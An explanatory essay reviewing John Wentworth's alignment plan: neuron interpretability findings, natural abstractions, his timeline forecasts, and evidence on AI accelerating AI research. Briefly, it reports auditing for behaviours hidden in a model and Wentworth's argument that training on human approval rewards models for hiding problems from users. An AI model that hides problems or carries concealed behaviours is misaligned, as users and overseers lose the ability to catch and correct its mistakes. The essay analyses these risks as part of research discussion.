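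Cammarata's clearest case is InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer had seemed almost entirely unreadable. He retrained the network with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the same data and size, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found that about 1.7 per cent were interpretable by its most generous measure. The new estimate is preliminary and depends on what counts as one job.

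His Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested this in more detail on one larger model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92 per cent of activations in most of the model's MLP neurons, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Given the description, another model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, although it only had to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, which is fairly easy. Some neurons do respond to more than one concept, including one that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes.

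In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the word "John" both times, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist.

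This suggests that Wentworth was wrong about neurons but right that much of the apparent mess came from poor descriptions. Cammarata likewise blames weak tools. But the better description used one of the simple units Wentworth had warned against. The "John" neuron also illustrates his complaint about language models. It is readable, but it represents a name that two unrelated things share.

Neurons may not be the right units everywhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a model to avoid packing extra concepts into these neurons, where they would interfere with one another, but to pack them into the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to need different tools for different parts of a network, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking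 in Silico*. In vision models, Goodfire finds that a rabbit takes up a few dimensions instead of one, with the ears in one place and the face in another. When a wolf walks, the model's activity moves through a similarly small space along with the animal. These findings are close to what the image editor needed, and Goodfire reached them without using natural latents.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) adds some measurements to the disagreement about larger models. It reports how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many, so there is far more to interpret even if each neuron is easy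 to read.

Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons chosen by their meaning steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, and help an auditor find behaviours that someone has hidden in a model. These results are useful, but Wentworth had hoped for a product so much better than prompting that the labs would have to copy it.

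### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis needs different minds to share concepts, and readable neurons don't establish that they do. Wentworth and Lorell wrote in 2025 that people and AI systems largely converge on the same concepts in practice, but that there is no theory that guarantees it. A commenter on the 2023 version points to research that maps recordings of brain activity onto the internal activity of language models. These mappings are encouraging, but they show only that the brain and the model contain some of the same information, which the two could still divide into quite different concepts.

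A more direct comparison comes from Cammarata, who trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had coarser concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had many neurons for particular cars. This seems to support Wentworth's theory, since the networks seem to make the same broad distinctions and differ mainly in how fine their categories are. But the test was an easy one, because the networks had closely related designs and learned from pictures that people had already sorted into categories. Some of the agreement may come from that sorting.

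### Starting from the world or from the network

At the end of 2024 Wentworth and Lorell were working on another project with an image generator, but *The Plan – 2025 Update* contains no result from it. In September 2025 Wentworth commented that anyone trying to apply natural latents directly to language models was probably "very deeply confused" about several things at once.

The 2025 update divides the work on abstraction in two. One part, territory-first work, looks for properties of physical systems that make certain summaries suit them, as chaos makes energy a suitable summary of a gas. This had been the main focus for several years, and it produced natural latents and the Telephone Theorem, which says that information can travel a long way through a system only if it is approximately conserved at each step. Wentworth and Lorell think natural latents can sometimes also split a summary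 into parts, for example by describing a circuit as separate wires and transistors.

Mind-first work would start by training networks of several designs on images or video, then look at what they represent and how, and check where they agree. Ideally, researchers would discover a general law for how patterns in the data end up inside a network, without already knowing what the patterns are. They could then use the law to read natural abstractions out of any network trained on the real world. Wentworth and Lorell say they understand this side less well. They think singular learning theory gives the right mental picture of learning, and they have found that sparse activity approximately satisfies some simple mathematical conditions on a network, but neither answers the central question.

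A commenter doubts even the mental picture. In its basic form, singular learning theory describes an ideal learner that considers every possible setting of the network, while real training moves in small steps from its current setting. Training would practically never find a solution with 1,000 parts that is useless until all of them are in place. If the network can learn the parts in chunks that each help a little, the time depends mostly on the largest chunk, which might have only 50 parts. The commenter has not worked this out properly or tested it, but if it is roughly right, what a network learns depends on the route training took as well as on the world.

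Cammarata gives an example of such a route. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Nothing in the world groups "iy" with "do it yourself", so someone reading natural abstractions out of that network would need to know which part of the neuron to ignore.

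## Which expectations did Wentworth revise, and how have they held up?

Wentworth attaches odds and dates to The Plan, so readers can check them. He made his biggest revision in the 2024 post, lowering his estimate of the chance of a good outcome from better than even to "definitely below 50%". The 2025 update gives no new odds or dates.

| Post | Chance of success | Time to advanced AI | Other forecasts |
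|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Better than even that The Plan works in time | Median of 10 to 15 years | About 5 years until alignment research has a shared paradigm |
| 2022 | Slightly more optimistic than in 2021 | 9 to 14 years, with a 20 to 30% chance of about 5 | The Plan takes 8 years by a private estimate, now down to 7; 40% that the field converges within 1 to 2 years on decoding networks' internal language |
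| 2024 | "Definitely below 50%" | About 10 years, or 2 to 3 years to criticality | In the 10-year case, an AI winter is likely within "the next year or so" |

### A field without a paradigm

A field is "preparadigmatic" when its members don't yet agree on which questions to ask or which tools to use. In *The Plan*, Wentworth contrasts alignment with launching satellites. Engineers launching a new satellite know the subproblems, which approximations work and what they can ignore, and they can expect this knowledge to apply to the next mission. Alignment researchers can make up answers to these questions too, but Wentworth thought most of them would fail on new kinds of systems.

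He called the shift out of this state "load-bearing" for his optimism. Progress on the theory of agency had been slow, and at that pace 10 to 15 years would not be enough. After the shift, researchers could settle questions by measurement. He compared a tool for extracting all the natural abstractions from a trained network to the first thermometers in the study of heat. With such a tool, people could check whether a model has the concept of a tree instead of arguing about it. He was less sure that others would join in, but he expected at the very least to have a workable paradigm himself.

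In 2022 this seemed to be on schedule or slightly ahead. Wentworth and fellow alignment theorists Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had ended up working on roughly the same problem, and interpretability researchers seemed to be approaching it experimentally. Wentworth based his 40 per cent forecast on this. In 2021 he had privately estimated eight years, with about three for the core concepts and five for getting them to work in practice.

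Two years later, he said he had lowered his odds because he had largely given up hope that the field would change in this way and speed up. He was still pleased with the theory.

The five years he allowed in 2021 run out this month. The 40 per cent forecast was partly right, since interpretability researchers put a lot of work into decoding networks. But in late 2026 they were still arguing about whether single neurons are the right units, which a shared paradigm would have settled. This miss counts only slightly against him, because he thought the field probably wouldn't converge. The private schedule has held up less well. The three years for core concepts ended in late 2024, and a year later, in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth and Lorell were looking for their next foothold and called the search "wide open, very exploratory".

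### The missing factor of three or four

During 2024 Wentworth and Lorell estimated that they needed to become three to four times as productive to be roughly on track. Wentworth considered this hard but plausible. He estimated that working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive, and he hoped that feedback from a working product would provide much of the rest.

The post doesn't give their target date, so any finishing date is an inference. If they were aiming for the post's ten-year timeline, they had 30 to 40 years of work left at their existing pace and would finish between about 2054 and 2064. If they were aiming for the five years left on the private schedule, they had 15 to 20 years of work left at that pace and would finish around 2039 to 2044. Waiting would also increase the speed-up they need. In the ten-year case, after two more years at the old pace, they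 would have 28 to 38 years of work left and eight years to do it, so they would need to work 3.5 to 4.75 times as fast.

One threefold gain is weak evidence that another will follow. The first came from finding an unusually good collaborator, which is hard to repeat, and the image editor that was supposed to bring in feedback had failed.

In 2025 a commenter who assumed a timeline of about ten years didn't see much progress relative to how close Wentworth had said they were, but admitted to not having followed the work in detail since summer 2024. Another commenter guessed that some 10,000 people in history had advanced the understanding of concepts at least as much as Wentworth and Lorell, and took this as a sign that a definitive theory was not close. This commenter could be persuaded to lower the guess to 1,000, but probably not to 100. The first commenter strongly disagreed and ranked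 Wentworth third among alignment philosophers, while still doubting that the mathematics was useful. These are impressions, but if even 1,000 is about right, a fourfold speed-up for two people would be far too little.

### Ten years, or two to three

Wentworth's 2024 timeline had two peaks. Which one applied depended on whether models like OpenAI's o1 and o3, possibly built on the next generation of base model, would reach criticality, the point at which AI can improve itself autonomously and in non-narrow ways. These were the company's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Wentworth's median guess was that such models wouldn't reach criticality and that the excitement about them was "very overblown", though he was not very confident.

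If he was right, AI still needed one more advance as large as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models, and ten years or so seemed a reasonable estimate for reaching criticality. If he was wrong, criticality was probably two to three years away.

The longer estimate followed from a comment Wentworth wrote on the 2022 update. He said his timelines would lengthen if a couple of years passed without another advance as large as the transformer and without a group of language models taking off by talking to one another. He judged that neither had happened. But these criteria made little allowance for large gains from training the same kind of network differently, and o1 and o3 were an early sign of such gains.

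In *The Plan*, he had also said he wouldn't change strategy much unless AGI timelines fell to about 18 to 24 months, because he would allow that long to "slap something together" from the best understanding available. He expected this to take less than a year but had added a safety margin. If he learned that AGI was two years away, he would spend a few more months making his algorithms for extracting abstractions efficient, then mostly apply them to interpretability.

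Two to three years is just above this threshold, so the rule did not require a change at the end of 2024. But a rule based on a single number works badly with a forecast that has two peaks. If that number is the median, the rule won't call for a change while the slow case is more likely, because the median will stay near ten years. By the time the fast case becomes more likely, much of the 18 to 24 months may be gone.

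### The winter that did not come

In 2024 Wentworth again predicted an AI winter, a period when interest and funding collapse, as they did in the 1970s and the late 1980s. He had also expected one around 2014 or 2015, when he told a professor that deep learning looked like all the earlier waves of hype. He still thinks this was basically correct until transformers arrived, before the wave had died down. In 2021 he wrote that he wouldn't be shocked by another winter, but that the models behind such predictions had "lost an awful lot of Bayes Points", meaning that events had repeatedly counted against them.

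Opinion did cool for a while. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* describes a rush towards short timelines after o1 and o3, then scepticism in 2025, until in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. Revenue and capabilities kept growing. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40 per cent at the end of 2025 to 94 per cent by September 2026.

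Wentworth's mistake was a common one. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. By his account, it seems to have solved one in September 2026.

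Wentworth predicted a winter only if the excitement was overblown, so the lack of one is also evidence that it wasn't. He gave no percentages, but suppose he put 70 per cent on "overblown", with a 70 per cent chance of a winter in that case and none otherwise. The chance of "overblown but no winter" was then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the chance of "not overblown" was 0.30. Once no winter has come, the probability of "overblown" falls to 0.21/0.51, or about 41 per cent. The models' progress should lower it further. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, so anyone who expected a quick economic upheaval was too excited, but Wentworth's doubt was about self-improvement.

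### How close is AI to improving itself?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that this time was about an hour in March 2025 and doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

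The most direct evidence on AI research itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution was probably the main reason. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also says it is plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

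A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. (She works at METR but was not part of the assessment.) Capabilities grow through better software and through more computing power. If the two used to contribute equally and only software speeds up, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Allowing for other assumptions, she uses a factor of two to three. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. In a simple model where both matter equally,

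software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment computing).

If computing is held fixed, doubling software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's estimate for today is around ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

This is not yet criticality. METR's measure covers capabilities in general, so the "non-narrow" part of Wentworth's definition looks fairly close to being met. The "autonomously" part is further off, because the tenfold figure describes people who work much faster with AI, and people still do the research. A doubled pace also need not keep rising, because ideas get harder to find and AI's help has to grow just to maintain the pace.

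Forecasters disagree about what comes next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates a probability of just under 30 per cent that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, up from about 15 per cent. Wentworth's two to three years, counted from the 2024 post, end between now and December 2027, so his forecast can't be scored yet, though the case he considered less likely describes the past two years much better than the one he favoured.

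### Handing the research to AI

Wentworth wrote in 2024 that in the fast case, a good outcome probably requires handing much of alignment research to AI. The main bottleneck would then be people's understanding of how to align an AI much smarter than they are. He makes this argument in *The Plan − 2023 Version* with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert explains that nobody can draw them, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. A better expert would help a little, but a client who understood geometry would help far more. Wentworth thinks people who ask an AI to solve alignment are in the client's position.

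He expects the usual training methods to make this worse. Training on human approval rewards a model for hiding problems, so users notice and fix fewer of them. Users who don't know what to look for are also the most likely to miss subtle mistakes. For similar reasons he gives only about a 10 per cent chance that developers can align AI just by rewarding good behaviour and fixing problems as they appear.

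The sketch leaves out that a client can often check work they couldn't have done. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell's own research, language models helped write Lorell's August 2026 proof about natural latents, and a proof assistant checked it, so nobody had to understand the proof to trust it. If AI can do more work like this, it might supply part of the missing factor of three or four.

But the proof assistant could check only the statement that people had given it. Wentworth and Lorell had chosen the conjecture, and no proof assistant can check that choice. Wentworth thinks people can't hand over the decision about what to prove.

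In the 2025 update, Wentworth and Lorell accept that short timelines would force them to outsource some work, but they expect people's ability to tell "slop from actual progress" to limit what they can outsource. They therefore plan to stay on foundations until "very late in the game". Under Wentworth's 2021 rule, if criticality arrives at the end of 2027, the latest his fast case allows, the time to switch was between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026.
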